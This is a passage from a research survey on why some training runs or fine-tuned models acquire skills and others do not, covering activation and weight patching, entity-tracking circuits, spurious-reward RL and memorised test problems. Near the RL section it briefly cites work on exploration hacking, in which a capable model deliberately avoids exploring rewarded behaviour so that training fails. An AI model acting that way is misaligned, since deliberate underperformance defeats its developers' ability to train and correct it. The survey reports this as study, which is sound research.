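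The patch replaced only the attention patterns, so the earlier checkpoint must already have had usable values and later parts that could turn that information into the right answer, but it lacked the routing. In another task, the model had the wrong routing and corrected it. The prompt was a sentence about John and Mary that should end with "Mary". The last position gave much of its attention to "John" before the jump and most of it to "Mary" afterwards.

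The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on one prompt, then measured recovery on the same prompt. With many heads to choose from, some of the gain may be specific to that prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, they also ranked the heads on several repetition prompts. On average, the top 16 heads for two prompts had about six in common, compared with one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from ten heads in one run to two in another, so for some seeds the list of important heads depends heavily on the prompt.

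*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a related test that moves a head's weights instead of its attention pattern. The experiment copied one head's weights from a mature model into the same head at an earlier checkpoint, where the model was doing worse than chance. The earlier model then computed the head's output from its own activations. In models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the transplant closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap. This is an impressive effect for a single head, though about a third of the gap remained even in the best case.

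Each experiment copied parts between checkpoints of a single run that later succeeded, not from a successful seed into a failed one. The patch by Baherwani and colleagues shows that a model about to learn the task lacked only the right attention patterns. A seed that never learns the task may lack the same patterns, but it may also lack useful values or later parts that can use them.

### Supplying the pattern during training

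Baherwani and colleagues also gave networks the right attention pattern from the start of training, which is the same kind of test as training the running value into the failed multiplication network. They needed tasks with a known correct pattern. In the first, the network receives 16 random bits and must output 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old bits, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. If a new bit depends on positions 2, 5 and 11, and these contain 1, 0 and 1, the new bit is 0. The positions stay the same throughout training, and the network has to learn them.

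A one-layer transformer learned this in sudden steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads together settled on the correct positions for one new bit. With different seeds, the model learned the new bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then added a constant to every head's attention scores at the correct positions, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each new bit depends on eight old ones, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the added constant, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

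The intervention supplies the correct positions, which are nearly all there is to learn in this task, so the result is less surprising than it looks. The second task is better evidence. Each cell in a row changes according to its own state and that of its two neighbours, and the network has to work out the rule from earlier rows. Telling the network where to attend doesn't reveal this rule. With rows of 512 cells, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they started to improve after about 100 steps when given the attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues caution that both tasks use fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find the right position from the content of the text.

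### Why parts do not correspond across seeds

Copying a head between two checkpoints of one run is simple because each head keeps its position in the network. Heads in models trained from different seeds don't correspond by position. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so their numbering is arbitrary, as is the numbering of units in an MLP. The directions in which a network stores information are also partly arbitrary, since one could rotate all of them together and adjust the weights to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that aligning two independently trained transformers requires one rotation of the residual stream, plus a matching of units and heads in every layer.

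In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one seed of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied them to other seeds without such an alignment. The autoencoders reconstructed the other models' activations worse than predicting the average would. By a common similarity score, 98% of the dictionary entries had appeared to match, so that score is a poor guide to whether a dictionary will work on another model.

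The remedy was a single rotation, which McCann fitted by running both models on the same text:

R = the rotation that makes X × R as close as possible to Y

After a rotation aligned the two models' activations, a sparse autoencoder trained on the first model worked almost as well on the second. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, which means that before rotation, the directions in models trained from different seeds match no better than chance.

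A rotation may still not be enough to diagnose a failure. McCann's models had all learned broadly the same things, so each direction in one had a counterpart in the others. If a failed model never learned to represent some quantity, the rotation will map the successful model's direction for that quantity to one that the failed model's later layers have not learned to use.

Attention heads are hard to match for a different reason, which is that a head may have no close counterpart in another run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-style models up to 50 times per design with different seeds. They compared attention patterns, which are weights between tokens and so don't depend on internal directions. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarities. In an eight-layer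 model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth.

Middle-layer heads were generally the least repeatable across seeds. In deeper layers, less repeatable heads tended to matter more for performance, though the correlation was weak. Training with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made heads more alike across seeds with almost no loss in quality.

Bali and colleagues found that the shared channel was more stable across seeds than the heads. Their similarity measure ignores rotations, so this result and McCann's can both be true.

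Since attention patterns don't depend on directions, a researcher could in principle take one from a successful seed and patch it into a failed seed without fitting a rotation. The researcher would still have to choose which head should receive it. Bali and colleagues match heads by their attention patterns, but if the failed seed lacks the pattern, it has no matching head. One could try every head, and any success would be informative, but a negative result would be hard to interpret because the heads might have the wrong values. No one seems to have published an attempt.

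Runs that share more of their history avoid part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues' reinitialised Qwen models all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last attention layer and the output layer, so their other heads and directions should still roughly correspond. They would be good candidates for cross-model patching.

### Forecasting acquisition from a precursor

Even if parts can't easily be moved between seeds, a researcher can check how far each run got by looking for a precursor, an internal change that appears before the skill does. Howe used the previous-token head as a precursor of induction and trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Howe's forecast is that induction appears about 975 steps after a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reaches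 0.10.

Seeds acquired induction in nearly the same order in which they passed this mark (rank correlation 0.977). After calibration on 15 seeds, prediction intervals about 300 steps wide contained the true time for all of the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs, where it was right for 10 of 10 seeds in a wider network and 9 of 10 in a new language. The rule would have failed when the learning rate was halved, because the delay more than doubled. A proportional rule, in which induction arrives at about 1.19 times the precursor's time, did better and covered all five new runs.

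Ranking the seeds by training loss worked equally well, but only 50 steps in advance. Some runs may learn faster than others, and the previous-token head may be an early sign of this. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the head's timing determines when induction appears.

All 30 seeds eventually succeeded, so Howe had to create failures deliberately. Howe trained ten networks on text without any repetition, where induction would not have helped, and five with only one layer, which made learning induction impossible. None of the 15 triggered the forecast.

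Someone comparing one of these networks with a successful one would correctly find that the previous-token head was missing, but this would be a poor diagnosis. The training text caused the failure in ten cases and the missing layer caused it in five, and installing a previous-token head would have fixed neither problem.

The previous-token head can also form without induction. Howe built a second language in which knowing the previous token helps even without repetition, and the head formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Counting the head as a precursor only when copying also improved slightly at the same time removed these false positives. A missing precursor therefore narrows the search to what happens before it in training. Diagnosing the failure would also require giving the head to a network from a failed seed and checking whether induction follows.

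### The number of dimensions in use

Most skills have no known precursor as specific as this one, so a more general signal would be useful. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked how many dimensions a network's activations effectively occupy. The measure, called RankMe, starts from the strength of the activations along each of their main directions. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, then:

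RankMe = exp(−sum of pᵢ × log pᵢ)

RankMe measures how many directions a model's activations spread over, so activations spread evenly over ten directions have a RankMe of 10. Billa trained transformers of six sizes on eight simple tasks, including addition and multiplication. RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps, then recovered. In all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and seed, RankMe reached its low point before the model learned the task.

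That perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same collapse happened for every task at every size. Since the collapse always came early, it would precede any ability learned later. The smallest network never learned to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers, although its activations on that task collapsed too. RankMe also didn't predict which of the hard tasks a network would learn first. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, RankMe for a logic task reached its lowest point at step 32, tens of thousands of steps before the model got any good at the task.

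Billa also intervened by freezing one layer of a two-layer network during the collapse. In one run, the network learned three-digit addition 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen and 8,000 steps earlier with the input layer frozen. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence. RankMe is therefore a weak explanation for why one seed fails where another succeeds.

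### A difference that predicts success and works against it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that a reliable difference between runs can be misleading. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. For each combination of settings, they did 15 runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. All the networks did almost perfectly on strings like those in training, but on strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

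Networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule if they had heads whose attention tracked violations, the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. However, only some of these heads appear to be a mechanism that the other networks lack. The researchers tested this by forcing all heads to attend equally to every earlier token. Networks whose heads had attended to the violations got worse at nesting, as expected. Networks with another type, which the researchers call sign-matching heads, got better at nesting. On these test strings, sign-matching heads had attended to the positions without violations.

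Sign-matching heads were also by far the more common type. They appeared mostly in networks that had learned to nest, yet they interfered with nesting. Copying one into a failed network on the basis of that correlation might have made the network worse.

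## Entity tracking: the same mechanism, made stronger

Copying a part from one model into another is much easier when one was fine-tuned from the other. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching for such pairs in 2024, to find out why fine-tuning on arithmetic had made LLaMA-7B better at keeping track of objects in boxes.

Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence, "Box F contains the". The right next word is "apple". Because the list names each object before its box but the final sentence names the box first, the model can't answer by finding the same phrase earlier and copying what follows. Guessing one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

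The researchers compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same arithmetic problems. FLoat-7B's training changed all the weights, while Goat-7B's used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Over 500 prompts, Vicuna-7B scored only one percentage point higher than LLaMA-7B, while both arithmetic models scored 16 points higher. The arithmetic models' improvement therefore did not come from further training alone.

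### How the heads find the object

To find the heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues made a scrambled version of each prompt with different boxes and objects. They replaced the signal passing between two parts of LLaMA-7B with the corresponding signal from the scrambled prompt, and measured how far the probability of the correct object fell. They worked backwards from the output to collect the heads whose signals mattered most, then dropped those that contributed little, which left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads.

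These heads pass information along in four steps. Five Structure Reader heads act where the list mentions Box F and gather information from that part of the list. Twenty Position Detector heads act where the final sentence mentions Box F, using this information to represent where in the list the object is. Seven Position Transmitter heads carry the position to the last word of the prompt, where 40 Value Fetcher heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output. The researchers inferred the Structure Readers' role only from their attention patterns, but they tested the other groups' roles.

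One test showed that the middle steps carry a position rather than the name of the box. The researchers took a prompt that asked about the first box in its list and copied in the heads' output from a different prompt, which asked about the third box. If that output holds a position, the model should name the third object in the list it is reading. In variations on this test, copying the Position Transmitters' output produced the predicted object at most 38% of the time. That is well above chance, but other heads probably carry some of the position too.

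The researchers then checked whether the 72 heads were enough by replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. The four groups also had the same functions in all four models, so the arithmetic models still used the same method.

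### Patching from one model into the other

Cross-model patching then shows which step improved. For Goat-7B, it works like this:

1. Give Goat-7B a prompt and record the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Give LLaMA-7B the same prompt, and replace the outputs of the same heads with the recorded ones.
3. Let LLaMA-7B finish the computation with its own weights.
4. Repeat this over many prompts, and compare the accuracy with what each model scores unpatched.

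Both models receive the same prompt, so any gain must come from something that fine-tuning altered.

Patching two groups raised LLaMA-7B's score above its usual level. Patching the Position Transmitters reproduced a substantial part of the improvement, and patching the Value Fetchers reproduced all of it, with a recovery fraction of about 1. Patches from FLoat-7B produced the same pattern.

The Value Fetchers come last in the chain and write the answer, so their output in Goat-7B already includes the benefit of every earlier improvement. The result for the Position Transmitters is better evidence of where the gain arises, because LLaMA-7B's own Value Fetchers still had to use the position the transmitters delivered. That patch shows that LLaMA-7B could fetch objects better than its score suggests when it received a clearer position.

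### Why the parts fit

Such a patch would first need a rotation if the models were trained from different seeds. But fine-tuning starts from the ancestor's weights and usually changes them only a little, so later layers still read roughly the same directions.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Zhou joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other and measured how strongly the changes in the early and late layers depended on each other. The average was 1.609 before fitting a rotation between the models and 1.615 afterwards. If fine-tuning had rotated the internal directions, fitting a rotation should have clearly changed the average.

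Patches can also go from the ancestor to its descendant. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* describes a model that gave safe answers to 3 of 36 test questions after it was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Copying in the activations of 17 attention heads from the original model raised the number of safe answers to 27, while the original model gave 30.

Compatible directions don't guarantee that a single patched part will work as well as it does in its own model. Zhou's measure shows when it won't. Let Y be the logit of the word that the fine-tuned model prefers minus the logit of the word that the base model prefers. Zhou calculated how much the fine-tuned late layers raise Y after each model's early layers:

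gain after base early layers = Y(base early, tuned late) − Y(base early, base late)

gain after tuned early layers = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)

dependence = gain after tuned early layers − gain after base early layers

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers produced a gain of 3.43 on maths prompts with the base model's early layers and 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. The base model was therefore already producing what those late layers needed. In the five instruction-tuned models, the average gain from the late layers fell from 2.44 with their own early layers to 0.76 with the base model's. Someone who patched only these models' late layers into the base model would wrongly conclude that the layers had learned little.

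Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers in one of four formats. One model received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other as a made-up code word. Both learned almost perfectly, but in all six pairs the late layers depended more on the new early layers in the model given the code word. This makes sense if the base model can already interpret "answer in JSON" but has to learn the code word's meaning from scratch.

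### Stronger heads, and more of them

The table suggests that stronger versions of the original heads explain only part of the improvement in entity tracking. In Goat-7B, the original 72 heads score 73% by themselves, seven points above LLaMA-7B, and the remaining nine points of improvement depend on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit in Goat-7B directly, they found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 in the same roles. The added heads did the same four jobs. Fine-tuning therefore added heads to the circuit as well as improving existing ones. The patching experiment used heads from the larger circuit, so it can't separate the two effects.

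In another experiment, the researchers kept the 175 heads of Goat-7B's circuit active in LLaMA-7B, with LLaMA-7B's own weights, and replaced the other heads' outputs with their averages. The score rose from 66% to 77%, closing about 69% of the gap with Goat-7B, even though the model used none of Goat-7B's activations or weights. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of LLaMA-7B's heads make the right answer less likely. If so, interference from those heads partly explains LLaMA-7B's lower score, and fine-tuning may have helped by reducing that interference. But keeping FLoat-7B's circuit, which is the same size, raised LLaMA-7B's score only to 69%, so the effect depends heavily on which heads remain active.

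The circuits are also incomplete. With all the Value Fetchers disabled, LLaMA-7B scored 19%, close to guessing, but Goat-7B, which has 68 of them, still scored 41%, and FLoat-7B scored 51%. The fine-tuned models seem to have other ways to fetch the object, possibly backup heads that take over when the usual ones are disabled.

### Moving weights instead of activations

An activation patch shows where an improvement is present, but the weight changes that produced it may be in earlier layers. To find the source, researchers can copy weights instead of activations, as in the head transplant between checkpoints of one run. Copying weights doesn't carry over anything the fine-tuned model computed in earlier layers.

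*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Its main example was an instruction to write entirely in capital letters. The researchers measured how far each transplant restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. Copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while moving weights pointed to single MLP units (neurons) in early layers. Disabling the middle-layer heads badly damaged the fine-tuned model, but restoring them in the base model helped only a little. Restoring the early neurons helped much more. They conclude that the middle-layer heads gather and route a signal that training had mostly written into earlier neurons.

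The Value Fetchers could be a similar case. Prakash and colleagues did not transplant any weights between models, so it is unclear how much those heads improved and how much they received better input. Transplanting only the heads' weights into LLaMA-7B would help settle this.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, extended the method by choosing, for each token, which model's weights would process it. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts, such as which real actors appeared together in a made-up film. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer almost restored the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere else instead gave almost no correct answers.

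In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights only on the actor's name was enough to produce the co-star. The base model's weights did the rest of the processing, so the base model must already have had a way to retrieve such facts once the name's activation contained them. The facts were new, so fine-tuning can add content that an existing mechanism then uses. In other cases, using the fine-tuned weights only on the last token was enough, and the late layers retrieved the co-star from a name that the base model had processed.

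### Is strengthening the general rule?

Prakash and colleagues suggest that careful training of base models could greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces dangerous behaviour. This assumes that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms the base model already has, and they tested one task on three fine-tuned models.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies chose tasks the base models already did well. The objection applies here, since LLaMA-7B scored 66% before fine-tuning on a task where guessing gives 14%. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematical problem that the models initially did badly on, and tracked which parts and connections belonged to the circuit. In three tasks, the connections changed two to three times as fast as the parts. They conclude that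 fine-tuning builds a new circuit, largely by rewiring existing parts.

The evidence for rewiring is reasonable, but comparing the rates exaggerates it. A part can stay in the circuit while many of its connections change, so we would expect connections to change faster anyway. Wang and colleagues also did not patch between the models, which would have tested whether the base model could use the new signals.

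In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used 12 fine-tuning tasks and three models to look for the limits of transfer. They patched the fine-tuned model's key-value cache, the stored information about earlier tokens that a transformer uses to generate text, into the base model. The base model generally took on habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, but it mostly did not gain skills such as extracting records into a structured format or converting Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

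This division suggests that the cache can trigger behaviour the base model is already capable of, while new skills need the fine-tuned weights while the model generates text. But a failed transfer doesn't prove that a skill uses a new mechanism. In entity tracking, both groups of heads that accounted for the improvement act at the last word of the prompt, so a patch covering only the earlier words would have missed them too, even though the base model already had the mechanism.

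Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses information without making the information any clearer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes on six base models and their fine-tuned versions to tell whether statements, some of them negated, were true. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were fine-tuned. Laubrock patched activations between versions and found that, from the middle layers onwards, the improvement came mainly from the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, changes to the statement's representation also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, although the probes could still separate the two kinds of text.

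The evidence is also divided on models that have learned to write out long reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model decides when to steer it towards particular steps. The paper concludes that reasoning models mostly learn when to use skills the base model already has. But the steering directions were trained on the reasoning model's own text, so they may have supplied some of the skill too. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) instead reports that training for reasoning produces new, specialised attention heads. Fine-tuning on examples added these heads steadily, while a form of reinforcement learning activated a few at a time and discarded many of them.

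Patching cannot always show which of these accounts is correct. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in two checkpoints of the open model Olmo-3, from before and after reinforcement learning. Probes read the carries about equally well in both. Dalton then copied activations between problems that differed in a carry, and in 64 pairs the model never gave the complete answer that the new carry required. Neither the probes nor the patches could show whether the two checkpoints used the carries in the same way.

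## Reinforcement learning that works from one starting model and fails from another

Goat-7B and FLoat-7B learned arithmetic from prepared examples. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts, so what it can already do matters more. When the rewards are verifiable, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks them, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the push on each answer depends on how it compares with the others in its group:

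advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model that gets 10% of its attempts right has a 34% chance of at least one right answer in a group of four. If it gets only 0.5% right, the chance falls to 2%.

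We should therefore expect this training to fail when the starting model almost never succeeds. But models with similar starting scores can respond very differently to it, which is puzzling.

### Checking and backtracking

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained one such pair, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models have about three billion parameters, started with low scores and went through the same 250 training steps. Around step 30, Qwen began to write longer answers and its accuracy climbed. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%.

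To find the reason, the researchers used another language model to count four habits in the models' written output: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved. Size alone doesn't produce these habits, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B still rarely backtracked.

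The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen, and it did just as well when every example solution reached a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real examples, left it at 30–35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

These examples all came from the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text chosen because it contained the habits. They trained a control version on text that mostly lacked them. After reinforcement learning, the first version performed about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little. A larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets of text into the same format, so imitation of Qwen's style can't explain the difference.

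This is good causal evidence, but it is all behavioural, so it doesn't show what inside Llama kept it from backtracking before the repair. Llama may have been unable to backtrack, or able to but very unlikely to try. Training on wrong solutions also worked, which slightly favours the second explanation, because those examples showed Llama when to backtrack but not how to reach the right answer. Probes and patches could help distinguish the two explanations. They would be better applied to the two versions of Llama trained on different web text than to the original pair, because those versions share a starting checkpoint.

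### Gains from random rewards

A few months later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improve even when the rewards carry no useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The model had scored 49.4% on this set before the training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in percentage points |
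|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The effect depended on the model. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with true rewards. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the rewards were random or incorrect.

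Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to another habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. When the researchers forced the untrained model to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

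Writing code can't fully explain the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for incorrect answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Writing code also doesn't always help. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers but did worse when it used code, and nearly all of its improvement came from switching to ordinary language.

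Coin flips reward and punish any habit equally often, so how they could strengthen one needs explaining. GRPO clips its updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one step. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases the model towards whatever it already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, their main runs did not improve, although some runs with other seeds did. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Chen and colleagues (2026), disputes this account and argues that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce by accident.

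Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised tests of the same models. Better prompts and answer parsing could close some of these gaps without training. A model that has only learned to put its answers in the format the scoring program accepts looks successful, but it has not become better at reasoning.

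### Memorised test problems

Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. On these problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement.

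In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, and used Llama and OLMo as contrasts. This work comes closest to comparing the internals of responsive and unresponsive models, but most of its detailed tests concern changes within Qwen.

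As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer, which was one sign of memorisation. Llama and OLMo got worse at both.

The researchers then patched activations from the trained Qwen into the original, one layer at a time. Patching MLPs recovered much more of the improvement than patching attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that the later layers have adapted to this signal. The patches alone are weak evidence for this. Recovery was already high in early layers, so the results show more clearly where patching stops working than where recall begins.

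The same patches recovered almost nothing in Llama. This fits the idea that Llama had no memorised answers to retrieve, but it had also gained little from spurious rewards, so there was little improvement to recover.

Replacing weights gives a clearer test. On a set of MATH-500 questions that Yan and colleagues classed as leaked, the trained model scored 98% and the original 78%. Putting the original MLP weights back into layers 18–20 lowered the trained model's score to 86%, removing 60% of the gain. The same change removed 42% of the gain on another benchmark, MinervaMath. But when they kept the trained weights only in layers 18–22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original's 50%. So these layers contribute to the gain but aren't enough to produce it on their own.

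The original model's 78% is puzzling, because a question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A difference in sampling or scoring could explain this. If so, the original model could already answer many of these questions some of the time, and training made it more consistent.

Yan and colleagues also built a test for individual answers. A probe in layer 19 flags prompts that look memorised, and the test then halves the activity of 50 MLP units in that layer. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, the probe flagged 79, and 19 became wrong again. On four newer benchmarks, it flagged only 3 of 330 questions, and accuracy barely changed. The intervention is therefore selective, but 109 of the 128 improved answers stayed right. Either the model can recall answers by other routes, or many of the improvements had another cause.

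If memorisation is the right diagnosis, the mechanism Llama lacks is a store of answers to one particular test. Adding it would raise Llama's score on that test without making it better at mathematics.

Other studies of model internals have no failed model for comparison. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to follow small language models as they learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. The models played much better after training, but the paper attributes the improvement to better use of features in the prompt and reports no sign of new strategic reasoning. Without a failed model, the experiment can't show which of these changes are necessary for training to succeed.

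### The same starting score, different readiness

Differences in architecture and training data complicate every comparison between Qwen and Llama. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided differences in architecture by starting reinforcement learning from 37 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B. They trained these checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either true rewards or rewards decided by coin flips, and tested them on 200 other problems.

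Between two of the checkpoints, saved after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining, the model became better able to learn from reinforcement learning, although both checkpoints scored 3.5% beforehand. With true rewards, the best of four runs from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%. The best run from the later checkpoint reached 55.0%, and even the worst reached 16.5%.

After that, readiness did not rise steadily with further training. The best run from a checkpoint at 1,469 billion tokens reached only 19.5%. Readiness also depends on the task. At 462 billion tokens, the model could hardly learn arithmetic, but true rewards raised its score on questions about invented people and cities from 3% to 97.5%.

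Random rewards began to work later still. Pretraining had two phases, a long one mostly on web text and a short one on selected material. None of the 200 random-reward runs that started from first-phase checkpoints ended at 50% or above, while 15 of the 96 that started from second-phase checkpoints did. Even in the second phase, outcomes varied widely between seeds, and at some checkpoints random rewards lowered the average score.

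The 15 successes depend on the main scoring method, which accepts an answer in several forms and otherwise takes the last number in the text. When Mao and colleagues required the answer on its own line in the requested format, all 15 runs fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. These models produced more correct numbers, but not in the form the prompt asked for. The second phase of pretraining also included problems similar to the test, so the jump may reflect practice at this kind of question more than a general change in the model.

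The matched scores of 3.5% may also hide a difference between the checkpoints. They come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Reinforcement learning uses varied samples, and one checkpoint may have answered correctly more often in those. Some checkpoints also wrote another question after answering correctly, which could cause the correct answer to be marked wrong. For a checkpoint of OLMo-3, a later model, ignoring the extra text raised the score from 15.5% to 53%.

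How often the starting model answers correctly seems to affect whether it learns from training. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) measured this frequency for many types of physics problem before training Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned all 10 types on which more than 10% of its original attempts were correct, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% were. Using a different reward or training for longer did not change this limit. Some of the rare correct answers were right by coincidence, so reinforcing them would not have taught the model a sound method.

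Mao and colleagues tested whether better samples explain readiness. They took the last checkpoint of the first phase and the first checkpoint of the second, and trained both on the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one gained 13.7. Better answers helped both models, but the later checkpoint improved more when trained on the same answers.

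The prompt matters too. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a late checkpoint that started at 20.5%. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs reached 68.5%, although the average fell slightly. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the successful runs must have drawn on abilities the model already had.

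The OLMo-2 evidence is entirely behavioural. It shows that something other than the visible score changed between checkpoints, but not which internal mechanism the earlier ones lacked. Researchers could look for that mechanism by probing and patching the checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, which come from the same run.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that a capable model could fail to learn because it deliberately avoids exploring the behaviour that training would reward.

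## Base and chat models: crosscoders and the false differences they report

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers had some idea of what to look for, such as a running value, a kind of attention head or a habit like backtracking. Often they don't, as when a developer fine-tunes a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some of them. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, and researchers use crosscoders to list them. If only the chat model shows some behaviour, a latent found only in that model looks like the mechanism that the base model lacks. However, many of the latents that researchers using early crosscoders listed as exclusive to the chat model turned out to be present in both models.

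### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder works on pairs of activations. The researcher runs both models on the same text and records their activations at the same layer and token, h_base and h_chat. The crosscoder reads both and gives each latent j a single strength fⱼ, which is zero for all but a few latents. It then rebuilds each model's activation from these strengths:

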